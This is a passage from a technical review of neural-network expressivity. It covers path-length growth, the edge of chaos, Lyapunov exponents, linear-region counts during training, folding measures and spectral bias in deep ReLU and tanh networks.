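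The ReLU bound contains an error. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, found that the last step of the proof drops a factor of 2 from the denominator, and the original authors confirmed it. In a wide network the base should be about √v/2 instead of √v. At v = 2, the usual choice for ReLU networks (He initialisation), the published bound implies that curves become at least a thousand times longer after twenty layers, up to constants. The corrected bound has a base of about 0.7 at this value and does not guarantee growth unless v exceeds 4. Price and Tanner (2019), in *Trajectory growth lower bounds for random sparse deep ReLU networks*, carried the error into their own theorem.

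Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick then calculated the expected length itself instead of a lower bound. For a ReLU network at He initialisation with n₀ inputs, n_L outputs and hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_(L−1), the expected ratio of output length to input length is approximately

C · √(n_L/n₀) · exp(−⅝ · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_(L−1)))

where C is a constant slightly below 1 that depends only on n_L. Here L counts the output layer. Depth enters only through the exponential, which shrinks the length. Twenty hidden layers of 100 units reduce it by about 12 per cent, and twenty layers of 20 units by a little under half. The variance of the ratio is at most n_L/n₀, however deep the network is. Simulations over hundreds of random networks matched the formula.

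The proof also shows why stretching does not build up. Each layer stretches some directions strongly, and growth would be exponential if every layer mapped its most stretched direction to the most stretched direction of the next. With independent random weights, these directions are unrelated. Some layers stretch a given direction and others shrink it, and at v = 2 the effects nearly cancel.

This theorem gives an average over networks, so it slightly overstates the length in a typical network. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) explains the gap with a process that multiplies a quantity by 1.1 or 0.9 at random. The average stays at 1, but the quantity shrinks in most runs, because one increase and one decrease together multiply it by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. With Caesar's formula for ReLU, twenty layers of 100 units at v = 2 shorten a typical small distance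 by about 22 per cent instead of 12.

### Why the theorems disagree

Part of the difference comes from the weight scale. A ReLU has slope 1 for half of its inputs and slope 0 for the other half, so χ₁ = v/2. He initialisation sets v = 2, which puts the network at the edge of chaos. *Dropout Universality* (2026) points out that this coincidence is specific to ReLU. Multiplying the weight variance by c² multiplies the expected length by a factor of c per layer, so a different v can make the length grow or decay exponentially with depth. The table gives the result for wide networks without biases.

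| Unit | Weight variance v | Stretch factor χ₁ | Change in length over 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.8 | 0.8 | falls to about a ninth |
| tanh | 2.5 | 1.2 | grows about 5 times |
| tanh | 6.3 | 1.6 | grows about 118 times |
| ReLU | 1 | 0.5 | falls to about a thousandth |
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | stays about the same |
| ReLU | 3 | 1.5 | grows about 58 times |

A long image is weaker evidence of complexity in a ReLU network than in a tanh network. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight in twenty layers makes the output about a million times larger but leaves every kink, and so every linear region, where it was. Larger weights also scale the signals of any two inputs by the same factor, so the correlation between them does not depend on v. *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that this correlation tends to 1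 at v = 2, though slowly. Large random weights therefore make curves long in a ReLU network without driving nearby inputs apart in direction, whereas in a chaotic tanh network they do both. The curvature formula does not apply to ReLU, because it uses the second derivative of φ, which ReLU lacks at its kink.

Later classifications support this distinction. *Spectral complexity of deep neural networks* (2024) divides activation functions into degenerate, sparse and unstable classes by how random networks behave as they get deeper, and places ReLU in the sparse class. *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2025) studies the boundary of the set of inputs for which a random network's output exceeds a given level. For ReLU, tanh and similar functions, the expected size of this boundary can vanish, stay constant or grow exponentially as depth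 increases, depending on a single number calculated from the network's settings.

Many random networks have exponential complexity without being designed for it, but it is not typical at the weight scales people choose, because of how gradients behave in training. Caesar shows that gradients grow or shrink going backward through the layers in the same way that small distances do going forward. In the tanh example, the squared gradient would grow by a factor of about 14,000 over twenty layers, which makes training unstable. In the ordered phase, it would vanish. Initialisation rules therefore aim close to the edge of chaos.

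Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, weaken the exponential effect further. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, found that these connections make growth in random networks slower than exponential, and often polynomial. If networks used in practice are exponentially complex, training has probably made them so.

### Length during training

Training can increase or decrease length, depending on the initial weight variance. In *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured the length of a circular path between two digits after the network had transformed it. Training shortened the transformed path when the initial weight variance was 16 and lengthened it when the variance was 3. In both cases, the number of transitions changed in the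 same direction as the length. They concluded that training trades expressiveness against stability, since a function that magnifies every small change makes a poor classifier.

In their 2017 paper, Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional ReLU network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image, on CIFAR-10 photographs, starting from the usual v = 2. Before training, the length of a path between two photographs did not grow exponentially with depth. Training increased the weights in every layer, and by the end the length grew exponentially with depth except at the pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values, and at the final layer, which has half as many units. Paths also became longer during training in a network trained on MNIST.

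This is the best early evidence that ordinary training can move a network into the regime of exponential growth. It fits another of their experiments, which added noise to one layer at a time of a trained CIFAR-10 network. Noise of size 0.25 cut accuracy by 70 percentage points when added to the first layer, but by only about 2 when added to the fifth, from which it passed through fewer layers.

But the evidence concerns length in ReLU networks, where larger weights alone can lengthen every path. The usual training loss for classifiers also favors larger outputs, because it decreases as confidence in already correct answers grows. The measurements do not separate this enlargement from additional folding. Region counts, the subject of the next section, can separate the two because they do not depend on scale.

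Good accuracy did not depend on the growth in length either. Raghu and colleagues trained a similar network with batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread across each batch of examples. After a few hundred steps, the batch normalisation layers were reducing the length. The researchers then replaced these layers with ones that penalised length directly. This network performed about as well as the one with batch normalisation, and considerably better than one with neither. The exponential growth looks more like a side effect of unrestrained weights than something the task required.

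Later experiments on the edge of chaos also found movement in both directions. In *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained a tanh network with one hidden layer of 784 units on images of clothing, starting in the ordered phase. The weight variance rose steadily, and the test error was lowest as the network crossed the edge of chaos. Further training moved it into the chaotic phase. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, could keep the network at the edge, and the penalty strength that did so also gave the highest test accuracy. "Chaos" here describes what would happen if the hidden layer were applied repeatedly to its own output, but the real network applies it only once.

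*Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2019) reports the opposite movement in DenseNet, a much deeper network, which began in the chaotic phase and approached the edge of chaos as its accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved. The networks in both papers performed best near the edge, where the distance between nearby inputs stays roughly unchanged from layer to layer.

### Lyapunov exponents of trained networks

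More recent work measures stretching at each input separately. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent at an input x is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which the network magnifies a small change to x, divided by the number of layers. It is positive if some small change grows and negative if every small change shrinks. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) notes that in a wide random network, a typical direction has an exponent of half the logarithm of χ₁.

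In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023), Storm, Linander and colleagues trained tanh networks to decide whether a point in the plane lies inside or outside a circle. In narrow, deep networks, the large positive exponents formed a thin ridge along the decision boundary. Away from the ridge, the networks magnified small changes in the input much less or shrank them. Training centred the distribution of exponents on zero, whether the initial weights were slightly too small, balanced or slightly too large.

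As the networks got deeper, the total magnification on the ridge levelled off, because the output only has to change by about one unit across the gap between neighbouring training points of opposite classes. More closely packed data raised this limit. The magnification along the boundary, in contrast, shrank exponentially as layers were added. In very wide networks the ridges disappeared.

A network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units, trained on MNIST, showed a similar pattern. Exponents were small or negative in the middle of each cluster of digits and larger between clusters, and the network made more errors where they were larger. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) also found ridges at the decision boundaries of neural ODEs, which are networks with a continuous flow in place of separate layers.

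However, a ridge is not a reliable sign of how complicated a decision is. In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) analysed the best possible classifier for two bell-shaped classes of equal size and spread under two training losses. They measured how strongly the classifier's raw score, before conversion to a probability, responds to changes in the input. The response is strongest at the boundary with squared error, but is the same everywhere with cross-entropy, the more common loss. Both classifiers have the same flat boundary halfway between the classes.

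The most direct measurement for language models comes from *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026). Farid measured the largest magnification by each layer and by the whole stack of layers, using eight prompts of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). The measurements were repeated at saved training checkpoints of two small Pythia models, one with 6 layers and 70 million parameters and the other with 12 layers and 160 million.

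Training made the individual layers far more sensitive. The average exponent of a single layer, after subtracting the overall growth of the signal, rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one. The exponent of the whole stack changed much less, from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger one. In both models, the magnification across the whole stack rose from a factor of about 200 to roughly 1,000.

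Together, the layers stretch much less than they could because their directions of greatest stretch do not line up. With perfect alignment, the magnification in the trained 12-layer model would have been between ten trillion and a few hundred trillion. The logarithm of the actual magnification was 52 per cent of the logarithm of this maximum before training and 22 per cent after. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick attributed the absence of exponential growth in random ReLU networks to the same lack of alignment. In these two models, training reduced the alignment further, though it could have increased it.

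The two trained models also reach a similar total magnification, although one has twice as many layers. This resembles the levelling-off that Storm and colleagues found, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and these also differ in width. Farid leaves open whether the pattern holds in larger models. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different measure, how much a model's internal path bends from one token to the next, and found that it also fell during training in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

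## How many linear regions networks have before and after training

Region counts can show whether a network folds its input space or only stretches it, which path lengths cannot show. Typical networks have far fewer regions than the exponential maximum. A deep ReLU network with random weights has about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of units, and successful training usually changes the count by only a small factor.

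### How a unit adds pieces

In a network with one input x, let z(x) be a hidden unit's weighted sum before it adds its bias b. The unit switches on or off wherever z(x) crosses the threshold −b. Each crossing adds at most one kink, so the number of pieces is at most one plus the total number of crossings by all units.

A unit can therefore add many pieces only if z(x) rises and falls many times and the threshold lies within the range of those swings. Suppose z(x) is a zigzag with 1,000 teeth between x = 0 and x = 1, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the teeth rise from 0 to 1, z(x) crosses any threshold 2,000 times, but its slopes are ±2,000. If the teeth are only 0.001 high, the slopes fall to ±2, and z(x) crosses the threshold 2,000 times only when the threshold is below 0.001. The probability of that is 1 in 1,000, so the average is 2 crossings. In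 both cases, the average number of crossings is the size of the slope multiplied by the probability density of the threshold, which is 1 here.

Many crossings thus require either steep slopes or finely tuned thresholds. Telgarsky's sawtooth network has steep slopes, which double with every fold. Smaller weights could keep the slopes at 1, but after twenty folds the teeth would be about one millionth high, and the next threshold would have to fall within that range. Hanin and Rolnick argue that neither is likely at a sensible initialisation, and that both seem hard to learn with gradient-based training.

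### Two theorems on the average count

In their paper on the complexity of linear regions, Hanin and Rolnick turned the crossing argument into an exact formula. For a network with one input, the average number of kinks in an interval I is

Σ ∫ E[ |z′(x)| · ρ(z(x)) · s(x) ] dx,

where the sum runs over all units, the integral runs over I, and E is the average over the random weights and biases. Here ρ is the probability density of the unit's threshold, given all the other weights and biases. The factor s(x) is 1 if a chain of active units connects the unit to the output at x, and 0 otherwise. With more inputs, a similar formula gives the average area of the boundaries between regions.

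The formula requires the weights to have a joint probability density, and the biases to have one even when all the other parameters are known. This condition rules out exact coincidences, such as a bias that is always a fixed function of the weights, but it does not limit the number of kinks, because slopes and densities can still be large.

If the weights and biases are independent, and constants C_grad and C_bias bound the average size of the gradients and the probability density of each bias, then the average boundary area per unit of volume is at most 2 · C_grad · C_bias times the number of neurons. The average number of regions along a line therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of neurons. At He initialisation, C_grad depends on the architecture only through the sum of 1/width over the layers, which stays small if the network is much wider than it is deep.

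The theorem in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* counts whole regions with any number of inputs. It again requires densities for the weights and biases, and no two connections may share a weight. Two further conditions must hold:

- For every unit, every input x and every whole number m ≥ 1, the average of ‖∇z(x)‖ᵐ is at most C_gradᵐ.
- For any k units, the joint density of their thresholds, given all the other weights and biases, is at most C_biasᵏ.

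For a network with N units and n inputs, and for any cube above a certain size, the average number of activation regions in the cube, divided by its volume, is then at most

(T · N)ⁿ / n! if N ≥ n, and 2ᴺ if N ≤ n.

T depends only on C_grad and C_bias, so depth can increase T only by making the gradients larger or the thresholds more concentrated. The bound also covers linear regions. The theorem allows correlated weights, so it can apply during training if neither constant grows too large.

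At He initialisation, gradients have the same average size in every layer, so a unit in the tenth layer should add about as much boundary between regions as a unit in the first. Hanin and Rolnick therefore expect a network with N units and n inputs to have about Nⁿ/n! regions over the whole input space, about as many as a single layer of N units.

Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) proved this for networks with one input, in the limit of very wide layers, in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*. They calculated the chance that a unit switches on or off between two neighbouring points and added up these chances along the input line. On average, each unit switches once, whatever layer it is in. Nearly all these switches produce a kink in the output, because a later layer hides a kink only if none of its units passes it on, which is unlikely in a wide layer.

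### A network with three layers of 32 units

The gap between typical and maximal counts is already large in a small network. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that any ReLU network divides a line through its input space into at most as many linear pieces as the product of (width + 1) over its hidden layers. In a network with three hidden layers of 32 units, each unit can cut each existing piece at most once, so a layer turns one piece into at most 33, and three layers allow at most 33³ = 35,937 pieces. In a typical random network of this size, each unit cuts the line about once in total instead of once per piece, which gives about 96 pieces.

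| | Typical random weights | Single layer of 96 units, maximum | Folding construction | Proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces on a line | about 96 | 97 | 33,792 | 35,937 |
| Regions on a plane | about 4,608 | 4,657 | 34,668,544 | about 148 million |

The figure of 4,608 is 96²/2. With the same number of layers and units per layer, the folding construction of Montúfar and colleagues divides the plane into about 7,500 times as many regions.

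A few random networks could have far more pieces than average, but the average limits how many. If it is 97, at most about 0.3 per cent of the networks can have 33,792 or more. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may affect how much the number of regions varies between networks more than it affects the average. With a single layer, almost all weights give the same number of regions, whereas in deeper networks the number varies.

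### Counts during training on digits

To see whether training increases the number of regions, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), reaching test accuracies of 95 to 98 per cent. They counted the regions exactly along lines through the origin (the all-black image) and a randomly chosen training digit, and averaged over six training runs with 100 lines each.

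Every network began with about one region per unit. The count fell slightly early in training, then rose, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value. The count followed the same pattern on planes through the origin and two digits, averaged over ten runs with five planes each. These planes began with about N²/2 regions, where N is the number of units, and training never produced exponential growth.

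Counts on these lines and planes can be misleading because the initial biases were tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so nearly all boundaries initially passed very close to the all-black image. By Kogan and colleagues' formula, adapted to 784 inputs, half of the switches on such a line lie within about 0.03 of that image. A typical digit is about 9 away, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In a plane through the origin, a network with 96 units would have about 4,608 regions, but only about 200 of them would extend as far as the digits. The total could therefore stay steady while many regions moved towards the data.

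A plane through three digits avoids this problem because it need not contain the origin. On such a plane, Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions of a network with three layers of 64 units inside a square around the digits. They found about 37,000, roughly the square of the number of units (192²), as they expected. The regions grew early in training and then shrank again. This supports the main result, but it comes from only one network.

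### Networks that memorise random labels

Recognising digits may not require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick set tasks on which more regions should help. They replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network could fit only by memorising individual images. The network had three layers of 32 units, and they averaged the counts over 40 training runs with 100 lines each. Randomising more labels increased the number of regions only slightly, and the count stayed within a small factor of 96, the number of units in the network.

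In a harder test, they trained the same architecture for 2,000 epochs on random points in the plane with random binary labels. The number of regions rose above its initial value of about 4,608, and rose further when the network memorised more points. With the largest number of points, training essentially failed. In a version with 5,000 points, no learning rate produced more than a small multiple of the initial count. Larger initial weights gave more regions at a given accuracy, but poorly scaled weights made high accuracy harder to reach.

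Qi and colleagues studied a similar task well beyond the point of failure, also using three layers of 32 units and random points with random labels. They trained for up to 50,000 epochs and counted every region in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Random labels | Before training | After 1,000 epochs | After 10,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
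|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,784 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 2,730 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,233 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,360 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 97 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 44 | 68 | 41 |

With 500 labels, the number of regions almost quadrupled but remained about 8,000 times smaller than folding allows. With 10,000 labels, almost all the regions disappeared. The starting counts differ by only a few regions between runs, surprisingly little for independently drawn weights. The runs may have started from similar weights, which would make the results weaker evidence about other initialisations.

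On tasks with a learnable pattern, training added regions. The same architecture went from 1,151 to 1,725 regions in 100 epochs on two interlocking crescents of points, and from 1,154 to 2,505 on a task with five classes. The collapse was milder on random points in a cube. With 100,000 labels, the count fell from 12,657 to 6,163 in 100 epochs, and with 10,000 labels it barely changed.

### Simplicity or failed training

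The collapse looks like a failure to fit the labels rather than the discovery of a simple solution. With 41 regions for 10,000 points, each region holds about 240 points on average. Within a region, the network can separate classes only with straight boundaries, which cannot separate 240 randomly labelled points. Qi and colleagues' plots also show that the network did not form an effective decision boundary. When a network cannot fit random labels, the training loss favours nearly the same prediction everywhere, which requires very few regions.

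It is less clear whether the collapse happened because the network was too small or because of the training method. The network has only about 2,200 weights and biases, so it may not be able to store 10,000 random labels. But the training method also affects the number of regions. With 5,000 labels, the usual optimiser, Adam, left 452 regions after 10,000 epochs, while plain stochastic gradient descent left 962. Adding a shortcut connection from the first hidden layer to the third did not prevent the collapse. With 10,000 labels, networks of width 16, 32 and 64 with this connection ended with 48, 115 and 98 regions. Even the widest has fewer weights and biases than there are labels, so this test does not settle which explanation is right.

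These results mostly agree with the 2019 memorisation experiments. In both, the number of regions rises by a small factor while the network can still memorise, and training fails when there are too many points. The cases with 5,000 points are harder to reconcile, because Hanin and Rolnick do not report a similar collapse in the 2019 experiments. They used batches of 128 examples instead of 32, which makes each training step less noisy. Their initial counts also match the prediction for the whole plane, whereas Qi and colleagues counted only inside a square and would miss any regions that moved out of it. Nobody has tested the effect of each difference separately.

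The upper bounds allow any smaller number of regions, so they do not rule out a collapse. Cases in which the network did fit something difficult are more informative about exponential complexity, and even in those the number of regions grew by a factor of about four at most.

### Targets that need few units but many to learn

Qi and colleagues also tested whether training can find a function that the network is known to be able to represent. The targets were one-input functions made of 4 to 32 straight pieces. The networks had three equally wide hidden layers of up to 64 units each. The researchers made three runs for each combination of width and target, and counted a run as successful if its largest error was at most 0.02.

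| Pieces in the target | Fewest units the line ceiling permits | Units that suffice with one kink per unit | Fewest units that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 108 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 150 |
| 12 | 4 | 36 | 138 |
| 16 | 5 | 48 | 144 |
| 24 | 6 | 72 | none up to 192 |
| 32 | 7 | 96 | none up to 192 |

The ceiling gives only a necessary condition, so networks of two to seven units may not be able to represent these targets. A fairer comparison uses a construction that does not fold. For a continuous target with Q pieces, Q units in the first layer can produce all the kinks and the initial slope. The other two layers only have to pass the result on, so three layers of Q units can represent the target.

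Trained networks needed three to nine times as many units as this construction, and none learned the targets with 24 or 32 pieces. In this set-up, gradient descent therefore missed solutions that make no use of depth, as well as those that rely on clever folds. A different optimiser or longer training might do better. The required size also does not rise steadily with the number of pieces, which suggests considerable noise.

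### Networks trained without labels

The number of regions also depends on what a network is trained to do. Self-supervised methods learn from unlabelled data, for example by training a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* compares three methods that use labels with four that do not. It counts regions on a plane through three images from different classes, after 100 epochs of training. SimCLR and MoCo also push the outputs for different images apart, while SimSiam and BYOL do not.

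| Method | Labels used | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | yes | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | yes | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon | yes | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | no | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | no | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | no | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
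| BYOL | no | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

Networks of similar accuracy can differ severalfold in their number of regions. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the ordinary classifier has nearly twice as many regions as the network trained with triplet loss but is slightly less accurate. On MNIST, MoCo has about twice as many regions as SimCLR but is much less accurate. The number of regions is therefore a poor measure of how much useful structure a network has learned.

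The gap in the number of regions between supervised and self-supervised methods is smaller at equal accuracy. SupCon had about 7,200 regions when it reached 83.7 per cent accuracy on MNIST, and SimCLR had 4,297 at about the same accuracy. All these accuracies are low for MNIST, where Hanin and Rolnick's networks reached at least 95 per cent, so the figures may not hold for well-trained networks.

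The experiments also include a deliberate failure, in which SimSiam is trained without its prediction head, a small extra network that keeps training stable. Without it, SimSiam drifts towards giving the same output for every image. Only around 5 per cent of the initial regions remained by about step 150, while a standard measure of the spread of the outputs did not begin its steady decline until around step 400. As with Qi and colleagues' random labels, the number of regions fell sharply in a network that stopped distinguishing its inputs.

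### Simple shapes do not imply few regions

Even if a network has few regions, their shapes could be complicated. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) therefore counted each region's faces (the flat pieces of its boundary). A region can have no more faces than the network has units, and they constructed networks that reach this limit.

The regions of ordinary networks had well below the maximum possible number of faces. A network with two layers of 20 units, trained to predict the risk to COVID-19 patients from five medical features, had no region with more than 22 faces out of a possible 40. During training, its most common region shapes became slightly more complicated, while the total number of regions fell. In a modified LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST, a random search found an average of 1,677 faces per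 region out of a possible 26,796.

Fan and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards simple functions, but a later theorem shows that simple shapes are almost unavoidable. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that the regions of a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs have at most 2d faces on average. This holds for any depth and width, and for all weights except a set with probability zero.

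The proof removes one unit at a time and tracks how its boundary splits the regions and faces. Each face separates two regions, so the average number of faces per region is twice the number of faces divided by the number of regions. For example, 96 lines in general position in a plane form 9,216 segments and 4,657 regions, so a region has 3.96 sides on average. The theorem gives the same limit of four for the average in a network with tens of millions of regions.

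Simple average shapes are therefore not evidence that a network has avoided exponential complexity. In the self-supervised experiments, regions averaged about 3.5 sides for all seven methods on both datasets, although the region counts on FashionMNIST differed almost tenfold. The LeNet-5 figure is also close to 2 × 784 = 1,568. It can exceed this average because the researchers chose regions by sampling random images, which favors larger regions. Fan and colleagues' networks with a high average number of faces do not contradict the theorem, because all their first-layer boundaries pass through one point and some of their weights grow without limit.

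### Measuring folds

Region counts do not directly show whether a network folds separate inputs together. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, introduced a numerical measure of folding. They follow a straight line between two inputs and record which units are on at each sampled point. Let D be the largest number of units that differ from the starting pattern at any point, and let S be the total number of switches along the way. The folding value is

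χ = 1 − D/S.

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches at most once along a line, so D = S and χ = 0. A positive χ means some unit has switched back. For example, the four-unit network from the beginning of this subject has three units in its first layer and g in its second. Between x = −1 and x = 3, its units switch six times in total, and all four end in a different state from where they started, so D = 4, S = 6 and χ = ⅓.

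The researchers trained networks on MNIST with 60 hidden units, arranged in from two layers of 30 to ten layers of six. Among the networks that reached high accuracy, folding correlated almost perfectly with depth (0.987). But this figure comes from at most six architectures and only from the random seed with the best-performing networks. Networks that trained poorly folded much less. A follow-up, *The Space Between* (Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues, 2025), also reports that folding increases with depth when the error on new data is low and decreases when that error grows.

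Network size affected how common folding was more than how strong it was. In a network with two layers of 30 units, about 35 per cent of the paths between different digits showed some folding. With two layers of 300, the share was 97 per cent, but the folding values were similar. The trained MNIST networks had much lower values than CantorNet, a network built by hand to have a jagged, self-similar decision boundary, where values reached nearly 0.8.

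These results show that trained networks fold their inputs, but not that the folding is exponential. Since D cannot exceed the number of units N, a path with folding value χ has at most N/(1 − χ) switches. A value of 0.8 therefore allows at most five switches per unit on average. The network with three layers of 32 units would need a value of at least 0.997 to reach the ceiling of 35,937 pieces on a line.

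However, coarse sampling could miss very fine folds. Lewandowski and colleagues recommend using no more sample points than the network has units, because they assume that a path cannot cross more regions than that. This assumption holds only for networks with one hidden layer, so their low values do not rule out many rapid switches between neighbouring sample points in deeper networks.

### Gradients during training and the number of inputs

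The theorems explain the counts before training better than those after it. Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that C_grad and C_bias are not guaranteed to stay bounded while a network learns. They expected C_grad to stay bounded in extremely wide networks, whose weights barely change during training, but had not checked every detail. If gradients grow exponentially with depth, as path lengths did in Raghu and colleagues' trained CIFAR-10 network, the bound could become exponential too.

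Large gradients do not by themselves create regions. Multiplying every weight by c gives the same regions as keeping the weights and dividing the biases in layer k by cᵏ. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the initial weight scale had little effect on the total count. But this evidence comes from small, fully connected networks. They expected similar results for convolutional and residual networks but had not verified the proofs.

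A bound that doesn't depend on depth can still be enormous when a network has many inputs. With 784 inputs and 96 units, the theorem's upper bound is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, regions per unit of volume. This is the number of possible activation patterns, so the bound rules nothing out. A single layer of 96 units has that many regions in total for almost any weights, because its 96 boundaries divide the 784-dimensional input space into every possible combination of active and inactive units. With 10,000 units instead of 96, the number of regions for a single layer has about 1,200 digits.

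Counting regions along a line or plane covers only a tiny part of such a partition. It can show that depth adds few regions along that slice, but not that the whole function has few pieces. The number of regions is also a poor guide to how far apart they are. Gaines and Bi proved that in a network with three layers of 32 units, any two regions can be connected by a path that crosses at most about 33³ boundaries, regardless of the number of inputs.

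## Whether trained networks are smooth and simple on the data

Region counts don't measure slope or show whether the regions lie near real data. Researchers have therefore measured trained networks in other ways, and have mostly found that the networks' outputs change slowly around typical inputs. But "simple" means something different in almost every result.

### Measures that take slope and data into account

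The input-output Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. Its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared rates, measures sensitivity to a small change in a random direction, because small random noise of variance ε in every input changes the output by an average squared distance of ε times the squared norm. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, calculated this norm for a classifier's output probabilities and averaged it over test images.

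*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measures a function's frequency content as the average frequency of the waves that make it up, weighted by their size. No program can find the shortest description of every function, so researchers estimate description length by writing a network's outputs in a row and compressing them with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which needs far fewer dictionary entries for 01010101… than for a random string of the same length.

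In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) measure how densely region boundaries lie around the data. They keep the trained weights, add a little random noise to each bias so that the boundaries shift, and calculate the average boundary area per unit of volume around an input. Averaging this density over the data distribution gives the local complexity. Their formula resembles Hanin and Rolnick's but uses one trained network instead of averaging over random weights.

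| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | average response to small random changes | the worst direction, and bends between the measured points |
| Average frequency | how rapid the waves are | how high they are |
| Description length | how much regularity the outputs have | steepness |
| Local complexity | density of boundaries near data | how much the slope changes at a boundary |

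### Sensitivity near and away from training images

Novak and colleagues trained a network on MNIST until it classified every training digit correctly, then followed three kinds of ellipse through input space. Some passed through three training digits of different classes, some through three digits of the same class, and some through random points far from any digit. They recorded the Jacobian norm along each ellipse and the transitions, which are the points where a unit switches on or off.

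Both quantities dropped sharply near the training digits, while the Jacobian norm stayed about level along the random ellipses. The network was also more stable between digits of the same class than between digits of different classes. In a plane through three training digits, the boundaries of the last hidden layer had moved during training, leaving the digits in areas with few boundaries.

Part of the drop in the Jacobian norm occurs only because training makes networks confident at training images. With two classes, the slope of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the slope of the raw score. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the probability's slope is about 250 times smaller in a confident network than in an undecided one with an equally steep raw score. Consistent with this, Novak and colleagues found some misclassified test images with Jacobian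 norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. Confidence cannot account for the drop in transitions, because transitions do not depend on the output probabilities.

They then compared thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, including 2,160 that fitted all of CIFAR-10's training labels. Networks with smaller Jacobian norms had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. Training on random labels raised the norm. So did training without shifted copies of the images (data augmentation), or computing each step from the whole dataset instead of a small batch.

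The number of transitions did not predict the gap when the networks differed in size, because larger networks have more transitions whatever they learn. A region-type measure therefore failed where a slope measure worked. The experiments support the claim that image classifiers have low average sensitivity near the data. Novak and colleagues warn against extending the finding to tasks such as weather forecasting, where there is less reason to expect similar inputs to give similar outputs.

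### Low frequencies first

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies of 5, 10, 15, ..., 50. The data were 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The network fitted the waves in order of frequency, starting with the lowest, a pattern known as spectral bias. The order was the same when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one, so the network was not simply correcting its largest errors first.

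The proposed explanation is based on the network's linear pieces. For a ReLU network with one input, the strength of the wave at frequency k is at most a constant times (number of linear pieces × Lipschitz constant)/k². A strong high-frequency wave therefore needs many pieces or steep ones. Both factors can grow exponentially with depth, so the bound allows a deep network to represent such waves. But steep pieces need large weights, and gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually. In the experiment, the weights grew as the network learned the higher frequencies.

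Rahaman and colleagues also moved the trained weights a short distance in random directions. The fast waves faded well before the slow ones, much as noise removed the teeth of Telgarsky's sawtooth. So weight settings that produce fast waves take up little of the space of possible weights.

To test this on real images, they trained the same network to separate two classes of MNIST digits after adding a wave to the correct answers. Slow waves damaged performance on new digits. With fast waves, the error on new digits fell early in training, when the network had learned the digits but not yet the wave, then rose again.

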